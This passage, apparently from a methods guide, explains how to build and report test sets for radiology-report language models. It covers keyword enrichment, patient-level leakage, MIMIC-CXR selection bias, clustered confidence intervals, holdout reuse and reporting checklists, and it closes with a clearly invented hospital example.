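Specificity can shift the other way. A report with no current fracture is harder to classify if it contains the word "fracture", as in "old fracture, now healed". The table shows a hypothetical archive of 100,000 reports, of which 2% are fracture cases and 4,000 match the keywords. The model wrongly flags 15% of the non-cases that match the keywords and 1% of the other non-cases.

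| | Reports with a keyword | Reports without | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| True cases | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Cases detected | 1,520 (95%) | 240 (60%) | 1,760 (88%) |
| False alarms | 360 | 956 | 1,316 |
| PPV | 81% | 20% | 57% |

The keyword reports alone give a PPV of 81%, which is too high for the archive. Developers who know that enrichment raises PPV might recalculate it using the true prevalence of 2% and the keyword reports' 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The result, 11%, is much too low because most non-cases in the archive are easier to classify than those in the test set. Adjusting for prevalence can't fix this without some information about the reports that the search left out.

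### Different keywords for training and testing

Weng, Liu and Chen used different keywords to select their training and test reports. Their models had to mark the words in a report that belong to a negative statement, such as "no evidence of aortic dissection", or to speculation unrelated to an abnormal finding, so that hospital software would not raise an alert over them. The team randomly divided their twelve alert words into two groups. They searched for seven of the words, including "fracture" and "pneumothorax", to collect 5,000 training and validation reports, and for the other five, including "tumor" and "metastasis", to collect 1,000 test reports.

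This design tests whether a model has learned how negation works or only particular phrases. A model that has memorized "no fracture" may fail on "no metastasis". The best of nine models had an F1-score of 0.992 on the training and validation reports and 0.958 on the test reports. Weng and colleagues took the small drop as a sign that the model generalizes. But the model had been trained on nine-tenths of the reports used for the first score, so some drop was likely with any new reports. A second test set, selected with the training keywords, would have shown how much of the drop came from the new words.

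Using different keyword lists for the training and test sets also only partly separates the data. A search for "fracture" can return a report that says "No fracture or metastasis", which matches both lists, so the training reports probably included many of the test keywords. The team ensured that no report was in both sets but does not mention separating patients. A woman with cancer could have a scan for thrombosis in the training set and one for metastasis in the test set. The same template could also appear in both sets, since one normal template may rule out pneumothorax and consolidation in the same sentence.

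The hospital's researchers dropped the separate lists in a follow-up, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They shuffled the same 6,000 reports into 4,200 for training, 600 for validation and 1,200 for testing, so all twelve keywords appeared in each part. They did not keep each patient's reports in a single part, arguing that patients return in practice. Of the 1,111 patients in the test set, 253 (23%) were also in the training or validation set.

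Removing those patients from the test set changed F1-scores by between −0.002 and +0.006. The two largest increases were for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, general language models that the team had not trained on the reports, so the changes probably reflect which reports remained. The result suggests that shared patients barely affected scores on this task, which is plausible because a sentence usually shows whether "no" applies to "fracture", and knowing the patient adds little. It is much weaker evidence about labels that rarely change, such as a history of cancer.

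There is also no sign that unfamiliar keywords made the earlier test harder. ALBERT, the best model in 2023, had an F1-score of 0.991 on the alert words in that year's test set. In 2026, a version of ALBERT trained on human labels scored 0.977 to 0.982, with every keyword in its training data. The comparison is loose because the team had also changed the test reports, some of the labels and the training settings.

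### An audit of lumbar spine reports

Developers can check what a selection rule does by comparing the words in the reports it keeps with those in the reports it rejects. Haidar, Emam and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Transparent, Reproducible Text-Based Phenotyping of Lumbar Intervertebral Disc Degeneration*, using 500 consecutive MRI reports on 386 patients in Riyadh. They kept 385 reports whose main diagnosis was degenerative disease and excluded 115, mostly for injury or earlier surgery. They based this selection on the radiologist's summary diagnosis, before any keyword processing, then searched all 500 reports for the same fifteen terms.

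| Term | Included reports | Excluded reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bulge | 53.8% | 14.8% |
| Mild | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| Dehydration | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| Central | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| Severe | 16.4% | 14.8% |

The first four differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and remained so when the team kept only one report per patient. Haidar and colleagues point out that a rule selecting for degenerative disease is bound to select for its vocabulary too, and the audit measures how strong this effect is.

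By the same figures, if the team had searched for "bulge" instead of using the diagnosis, they would have found about 207 of the 385 degenerative reports and about 17 of the 115 others. The resulting set would have been 92% degenerative, but it would have missed 46% of the degenerative reports. A model tested on that set would never have to handle reports that describe disc disease only as "protrusion" or "desiccation".

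Searching a database field instead of the report text can also skew the sample by year. The archive had a separate field for keywords describing the discs, but it was empty in 69% of the 2023 records and 34% of the 2025 records, so searching it would have underrepresented 2023.

### The MIMIC-CXR test set

The standard MIMIC-CXR test set was selected by content, which can affect results across the field. Johnson and colleagues first chose reports for a radiologist to label, using stratified sampling to cover the various diseases. They then put every examination of those patients in the test set. No patient appears in both the training and test sets, but the test patients are unusually ill. Of the 293 test patients, 98.3% had at least one examination with a finding, compared with 68.4% of training patients. The test patients averaged about 11 examinations each, against 3.4 in training, partly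 because patients with many reports were more likely to have one chosen.

*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that 41.3% of training reports but only 19.8% of test reports were "No Finding". Nguyen, Chen and colleagues seem to have counted each training report once per image, since their total of 371,951 equals the number of training and validation images in Johnson and colleagues' paper. Johnson and colleagues' figures, which count examinations and use different labels, are 23.5% and 10.9%, so the share roughly halves either way. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) found a similar shift for edema, or fluid in the lungs. Among reports labeled for edema, about 40% were positive in the training set and 52% to 53% in the test set.

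Nguyen and colleagues also found fewer negative statements, such as "no pneumonia", in the test set (0.255 per report) than in the training set (0.485). Selection for disease can't be the whole explanation, because the validation set has only 0.232 per report. That set is a random sample of 500 patients, and its share of "No Finding" reports (40.9%) is close to the training set's.

Whatever its cause, this difference may have affected which model looked better. The team compared a program that retrieves sentences from old reports with a language model that writes new ones. The retrieval program was 2.9 points better at including the right negative statements, but the language model was 7.7 points better on reports whose referral mentioned pneumothorax, where the training and test sets were most alike in this respect. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that MIMIC-CXR was an inappropriate benchmark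 for report-writing models. Researchers still use it. *CCS* (2026), for example, reports results on 2,461 examinations from the official test set.

### Sampling beyond the keywords

The simplest remedy is to draw a random sample from the whole archive alongside the keyword sample and report the two scores separately. The keyword sample supplies enough cases to study, and the random sample measures how well the model does on the archive's usual mix of reports. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, a Danish study of how people label reports, used 84 reports found with search words and 116 chosen in other ways, including 29 chosen purely at random. A random sample of 29 is of little use for scoring a model, because at 90% accuracy the standard error is 5.6 percentage points.

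Developers can combine samples into one estimate if they know each report's chance of selection. They give report i a weight wᵢ equal to 1 divided by that chance, and set cᵢ to 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimated accuracy for the archive is

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

To estimate sensitivity, they include only the true cases in both sums. In the hypothetical archive, suppose they draw 400 of the 4,000 keyword reports and 600 of the 96,000 others. Each keyword report then stands for 10 reports and each of the others for 160. On average, the sample has 160 cases with a keyword and 2.5 without, and the weighted sensitivity is

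(10 × 152 + 160 × 1.5) / (10 × 160 + 160 × 2.5) = 88%

The weights remove the bias but leave a lot of uncertainty, because one case without a keyword counts as much as sixteen cases with one. If the 600 reports include no case, which has about an 8% chance of happening, the estimate would be around 95%. A second, broader list of words such as "deformity" would help, because developers could sample a larger share of the reports that match only that list, find more of the missed cases and give each one a smaller weight.

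Outsiders can't reweight the MIMIC-CXR test set exactly, because Johnson and colleagues don't give the sampling probabilities. Outsiders could count each test examination without a finding about twice, which would roughly restore the balance between normal and abnormal examinations, but the abnormal ones would still come from unusually ill patients.

A sample of reports without keywords also helps estimate how many cases the search missed. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* treated CT reports without its keywords as negative. The team checked 300 of these at random and reported no definite missed case (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.22%), though two or three used ambiguous phrases such as "viable tumor".

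If a check of 300 reports without keywords finds no missed cases, at least 98.8% of the presumed negatives are probably correct. This is weaker evidence that the search found most cases. In the hypothetical archive, the search found 1,600 cases, but a miss rate of 1.22% among the 96,000 reports without keywords would mean about 1,170 more. The true number of missed cases there is 400, and a check of 300 reports would still have a 29% chance of finding none of them.

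Developers also need to finalize the keyword list before they see scores. If they drop "compression deformity" from the search after seeing that the model keeps missing it, the score will rise although the model is no better. They should save the exact search, including which parts of the report it covers and how it handles spelling variants and negation. Haidar and colleagues published their dictionary with its negation rules, so others can repeat or challenge the search.

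### Enriched or representative

Enriched test sets are most justified for rare, dangerous findings. At 2% prevalence, a random test set of 500 reports has about ten cases, too few to distinguish a model that detects 95% of cases from one that detects 80%. A set of the same size with 40% cases has 200, which is enough. Enrichment also helps when comparing models, because most models get the easy normal reports right and their scores on those reports differ little.

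The argument for representative tests is that a hospital will use the model on the archive's actual mix of reports. Staff will stop reading a model's alerts if too many are false, and an enriched test alone can't show how many will be. The most accurate model on a test set full of disease may also not be the best one for a department where most reports are normal.

Most hospitals need both a random sample and a keyword-enriched one, and labeling a few hundred random reports takes little work compared with labeling thousands to find enough cases. If a team can label only one sample, it should choose based on the decision it has to make. A random sample is better for a tool that sends alerts about a common finding. If the finding is rare, an enriched sample is the only practical option, and the team should describe the result as sensitivity among reports that contain the keywords.

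## A worked test set from a large archive, and how to report it

Suppose a hospital has 1,000,000 radiology reports on 200,000 patients, collected over ten years. It wants a model that sorts each new report into one of four groups: no follow-up, a routine follow-up scan, a referral to a specialist, or an urgent call to the referring doctor. About 70% of reports need no follow-up and 2% need an urgent call. All the numbers for this hospital are invented.

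### From a million reports to two thousand

The hospital starts by writing down the intended use, because this determines what counts as leakage. The model will sort the hospital's own reports next year, and about half will be on patients whose earlier reports are in the training data. The test therefore needs separate scores for new and returning patients.

| Step | Patients left | Reports left |
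|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reserve a random 10% of patients | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Remove patients exposed at an earlier stage | 19,000 | 95,000 |
| Draw one report per patient | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Flag near-duplicates of training text (7,600 flagged) | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Draw a random arm and a keyword arm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Have experts label the reports | 2,000 | 2,000 |
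| Freeze the test set | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The hospital merges duplicate record numbers, then uses a keyed hash to assign each patient to the training or test side. It does this before any pretraining, fine-tuning or prompt writing, because removing a patient from a finished model would mean retraining it. To test the model on returning patients, the hospital also holds out the latest report from each of 500 training patients, whose earlier reports the model may train on.

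**Removing exposed patients.** An earlier project used reports on 10,000 randomly chosen patients to write prompts and train a labeling tool. About 1,000 of these patients are in the reserved group, so the hospital moves all their reports, about 5,000, to the training side. Moving only the reports that the project used would leave the same patients on both sides. If the project had studied only cancer patients, this step would leave too few of them in the test set, and the hospital would have to report that.

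The hospital draws one report per patient after removing the exposed patients, so it won't have to discard any drawn reports. It records how many reports each patient had, because it needs that number to draw the random arm.

**Flagging near-duplicates.** A program compares the 19,000 test reports with the roughly 905,000 training reports and flags 40% of the test reports as near-duplicates, mostly template text. The hospital keeps them all because it wants to score template text and free text separately. It sets the similarity threshold before scoring any model, so that the results can't influence the choice.

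**Drawing the two arms.** A plain draw from the 19,000 would give every patient equal weight. The hospital instead gives each patient a chance of selection proportional to their number of reports, n. Each of the patient's reports had a 1/n chance of being the one drawn, so for every report the overall chance is

(1/n) × (n × 1,000/95,000) = 1,000/95,000

This works as long as no patient has more than 95 reports. The random arm then has the archive's usual mix of reports, but no patient appears twice.

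The hospital draws the keyword arm second, because drawing it first would remove urgent reports from the random arm. About 1,800 of the remaining reports contain a listed word, such as "urgent" or "telephoned", and the hospital draws 1,000 of these. The random arm contains only about 20 urgent reports, and the keyword arm adds about 160. The keyword arm uses more than half of the matching reports, so it can't favor frequent patients in the same way, and its scores apply to one report per patient.

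**Labeling.** Two radiologists label every report separately, and a third settles disagreements. They don't see the model's output, which could sway them toward its answer. The hospital shuffles the two arms together with the 500 reports on returning patients so that the radiologists can't tell which group a report belongs to. At a minute per report, labeling all 2,500 takes the two radiologists about 83 hours in total.

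Before anyone scores a model, the hospital freezes the test set by saving the report identifiers, a checksum of each text, the labels, the near-duplicate flags, the keyword list and the seeds. If it later corrects a label, it gives the test set a new version number and scores every model again. It keeps the 17,000 patients it didn't draw reserved for later test sets.

### How precise a thousand reports are

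If a model is right on 90% of reports, the standard error of its accuracy on 1,000 independent reports is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±1.9 points. A margin of ±1 point would require about 3,460 reports.

Suppose that the hospital had instead chosen 200 patients and labeled five reports on each. With m reports per patient and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same patient, the variance of the score is larger than for independent reports by a factor called the design effect:

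design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 1,000 reports then give about the same precision as 455 independent ones (1,000/2.2), and the margin is ±2.8 points.

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent reports | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 714 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 455 | ±2.8 points |
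| 1 | 5.0 | 200 | ±4.2 points |

In the last row, every report on a patient gives the same result. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring more than one then has no advantage. Even at ρ = 0.3, an unlimited number of reports on the same 200 patients would give at most as much information as 200/0.3, or about 667, independent reports. Labeling one report on each of 1,000 patients would use the radiologists' time better.

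No published figure for ρ seems to exist for report models. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, but for people in groups, not for model errors. For a closer comparison, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for language models on three general tests with groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups made the standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as ignoring them. With the average group sizes in those tests, the design effect formula gives correlations of about 0.09, 0.28 and 0.54. A value of 0.3 is therefore plausible, but a hospital should calculate its own.

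The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of reports. When they don't, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the mean for m if the numbers vary little, or the maximum to be cautious. Neither works well for a typical archive. In the Mount Sinai sample, at ρ = 0.3, the mean gives a design effect of 2.2 and the maximum gives 27. The right value for m is the number of reports per patient averaged over reports rather than over patients, which is 12.5 in this sample and gives a design effect of about 4.5.

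All this applies to test sets that take several reports from each chosen patient. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how the sample was drawn as well as on whether members of a cluster are alike. If 1,000 reports are drawn individually from a very large archive, few will share a patient, so the adjustment would be small.

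### Small groups and comparisons

The ±1.9 points apply to the whole random arm, and smaller groups have wider margins. The usual formula fails when a group is small or the model makes almost no errors. If the model gets all 40 reports of some type right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certain to be 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which a standard statistics library can calculate, is 91.2% to 100%.

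Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals did better. With small sets of grouped questions, the usual interval was unreliable even after adjustment for the groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a reliable adjustment, so a hospital with twelve radiologists shouldn't rely on an adjustment that groups reports by author.

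Two models tested on the same reports should be compared report by report, as Miller recommends. Suppose one scores 90% and the other 92% on the random arm. Only the second model is right on 40 reports, and only the first is right on 20. The standard error of the 2-point difference is 0.8 points, so the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives −0.5 to 4.5 points, which would leave it unclear whether the second model was better. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalyzed a public ranking of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

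### Resampling by patient

When a test set has several reports per patient, developers can get an interval without estimating ρ by resampling patients:

1. List the patients in the test set, say 200.
2. Draw 200 from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
3. Take all the test reports of each patient drawn, and count them twice if the patient came up twice.
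4. Calculate the score on these reports.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single reports would treat reports from the same patient as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose the model fails on all five of one patient's reports because the radiologist keeps copying forward an unusual phrase. Resampling by patient includes or omits those five errors together, as a new sample of patients would.

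Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a plain average, because a formula gives the clustered standard error directly. The program adds up each patient's deviations from the mean score, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of reports. Resampling is more useful for measures such as the F1-score. In the hospital's random arm, each patient has one report, so resampling by patient is the same as resampling by report.

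### When the archive is used up

If the hospital has already pretrained its model on all million reports, none of the 200,000 patients can be held out. The easiest solution is to wait for reports on new patients. The hospital produces 100,000 reports a year, half of them on patients who are not in the archive, so about 4,000 usable reports arrive each month. That is enough for a random arm within a month, but a keyword arm would take about three months because only one report in ten contains a listed word. People new to the hospital may be healthier than returning patients, so the hospital should compare the two groups' ages and types of examination.

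A team that can't wait for new reports can test on another hospital's reports, which also changes the authors and templates, or retrain the model without the patients reserved for testing. If it does neither, it can still publish a score on old reports, as long as it states that the model trained on them.

### When there is no patient key

Missing patient identifiers are a problem mainly when the training set is large. Suppose that developers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 reports drawn at random from an archive of a million and did no other training on the archive. If the patient in an average test report has 11.5 other reports in the archive, as at Mount Sinai, the chance that the 5,000 include at least one of them is at most about 6%. Even if the model scored 15 points higher on patients it had seen in training, its score on all test reports would be only 0.9 points above its score on reports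 from new patients. If the developers had trained on 800,000 reports, nearly every returning patient would be in the training data. To test the model on new patients, they would then need reports from another hospital, or a coded patient key from whoever holds the original records.

Without a key, developers also can't calculate ρ or resample by patient. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* (2026), a survey of 536 people in 12 groups, had a similar problem because the data no longer showed who was in which group. The researchers calculated the design effect for a range of assumed correlations and found that their sample was equivalent to 373 independent people at a correlation of 0.01 and 100 at 0.10. They present this as a guide to the possible loss of precision, not a substitute for measuring it. A hospital could publish the same kind of range, but the range would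 describe only the margin of error, not any leakage.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Developers who see a test score usually change the model, test it again and keep the changes that raise the score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that this can easily overfit a model to the test set.

Picking the version with the best test score can raise the reported score by chance alone. If twenty versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 90% and make errors independently, the best score on 1,000 reports would be about 91.8% on average. Real versions tend to fail on the same reports, so the gain would be smaller.

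*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number of test examples needed for T versions. If the developers see no scores until all versions are finished, they need

ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it for any version. For ten versions, an error of 3 points and a 5% chance, this is about 3,330 reports. If they see each score before making the next version and use a fresh test set every time, the total is T times as large, or about 33,300. These formulas hold for any level of accuracy, so they ask for more reports than the usual margins would suggest.

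Experience with image benchmarks is more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers made for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections developers had used for years. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but there was little or no sign that repeated use of the old ones was the cause, and the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. However, the original test sets have at least 10,000 images each. With 1,000 reports, chance differences between versions are larger, so picking the best version raises the score more.

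*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) presents methods that limit how much each test reveals when developers keep updating a medical algorithm. A hospital could apply this idea by having someone outside the development team hold the labels and report only whether each new version meets a threshold set in advance. Dwork and colleagues offer another method for checking many successive models on one test set, with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting.

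A simpler option for the invented hospital is to draw new test sets from its 17,000 unused patients, who could supply up to 17 more random arms of 1,000. It should log every time someone scores a model on each test set, and draw a new test set before any decision that depends on a difference of a point or two.

### What the checklists require

Two of the five checklists and scoring tools on this subject call for a patient-level split. The other three mainly call for a clear account of what the researchers did.

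| Checklist | Split unit | Main requirements on test independence |
|---|---|---|
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | Patient | Independent training, validation and test sets, with a separate set for choosing prompts |
| METRICS, item 18 | Patient | Split before any processing that could leak information |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 update | Not specified | Disclosure of any overlap between test data and training or adaptation data |
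| TRIPOD-LLM | Not specified | Dates and sources of all data, and whether the test data were held out |
| REFINE | Patient, date or site, as examples | Confirmation that no test data influenced training, fine-tuning or prompts |

MI-CLAIM-GEN, by Miao and colleagues, comes closest to covering the whole procedure. Besides the patient-level split, it calls for the number of patients removed at each selection step, details of the annotators and their agreement, and the random seeds. If researchers selected patients by words in their notes, it also calls for the keyword list. The table of counts for the invented hospital would provide the number of patients removed at each step.

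METRICS covers research on medical images, but its rule on data splitting also applies to text. A study loses the credit for data splitting if it splits by scan, or if it scales features or fills in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting. The equivalent mistake with reports would be to choose a classifier's words from all million reports before splitting them.

In *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated MI-CLEAR-LLM to cover models that hospitals run and adapt themselves. They recommend stating whether the people who wrote the prompts were blinded to the test data. They also recommend calling reports used for writing prompts "prompt development data" instead of "training data", since writing a prompt doesn't change the model.

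Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) state that *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, so a study with a report-level split could satisfy every item. The guideline does require the dates of the oldest and newest text in the development and test data, which help readers judge whether a model could have trained on the test reports. For studies that test models on patient records, it also requires the number of patients in each analysis. A reader who sees 1,000 test reports from 200 patients can tell that the margin of error needs adjusting.

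Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, define testing as a "strictly unseen hold-out evaluation performed once". This definition is stricter about reuse than the other four. They also require researchers to report earlier uses of the dataset, particularly by the same team or institution. But they list study date alongside patient identifier as a way to ensure independence, and a split by date alone can leave the same patients in both the training and test sets.

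None of these five requirements mentions templates or near-duplicate text, so a study could meet them all and still have thousands of identical normal reports in both its training and test sets.

### How often studies report test independence

*Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 studies published in leading medical journals between November 2022 and June 2024. Only 21 (13.2%) clearly reported whether the researchers had used any test data to train the model or develop prompts, including 1 of the 18 radiology studies. With so few radiology studies, the true rate for the field could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, so the figures don't show that radiology was worse than other fields.

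The other 138 studies may or may not have had leakage. Many tests of commercial chatbots involve no local training set, so the researchers may not have thought the question of independence applied. Others may have separated their data carefully without describing how. The first version of MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared in September 2024, too late for any of the researchers to have followed it. Researchers who disclose an overlap have reported on independence, even though their test data are not independent.

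Reporting in general shows no sign of rapid improvement. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to December 2024 and compared those published before and after TRIPOD-LLM came out in July 2024. The share that gave their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and no other item on model reporting changed significantly. Many of the later studies were probably finished before the guideline existed. The review did not record whether studies reported test independence, so it can't be used to update Ko's figure.

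### A model methods paragraph and table

The invented hospital could describe its test set like this:

> The model sorts one hospital's new radiology reports into four follow-up groups. The archive had 1,000,000 reports on 200,000 patients, from January 2016 to December 2025. Before any modeling, the team reserved a random 10% of patients, then removed 1,000 of them whose reports an earlier project had used. It drew one report from each of the remaining 19,000 patients, then selected a random arm and a keyword arm of 1,000 reports each from those reports. None of these 2,000 patients had reports in the hospital's pretraining, fine-tuning or prompt development data. To test returning patients, the team used the latest report of 500 training patients and trained only on their earlier reports. The base model's developer does not disclose the model's training data. The team classed a test report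 as template text if its three-word sequences had a Jaccard similarity of at least 80% with those of a training report. Two radiologists labeled each report without seeing the model's output, and a third settled disagreements. The prompt writers had not seen the test reports. The team froze the test set on March 2, 2026, and scored one model on it once. The supplement gives the keyword list, the seeds and the number of patients removed at each step.

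The score for all reports weights new patients (90.0%) and returning patients (93.0%) equally because the hospital expects equal numbers of reports on each. The scores for template text and free text come from the random arm, so they cover new patients only. A program that always chose "no follow-up" would score about 70%.

| Reports | Number tested | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, weighted for expected use | 1,500 | 91.5% | 90.0% to 93.0% |
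| Unseen patients | 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Template text | 400 | 99.0% | 97.5% to 99.6% |
| Free text | 600 | 84.0% | 80.9% to 86.7% |

The hospital should report urgent calls separately, because they are too rare to affect overall accuracy much. The model found 18 of the 20 urgent reports in the random arm, or 90%, with an interval from 70% to 97%. In the keyword arm it found 144 of 160, also 90%, with a narrower interval from 84% to 94%. The keyword result applies only to urgent reports that contain one of the listed words.
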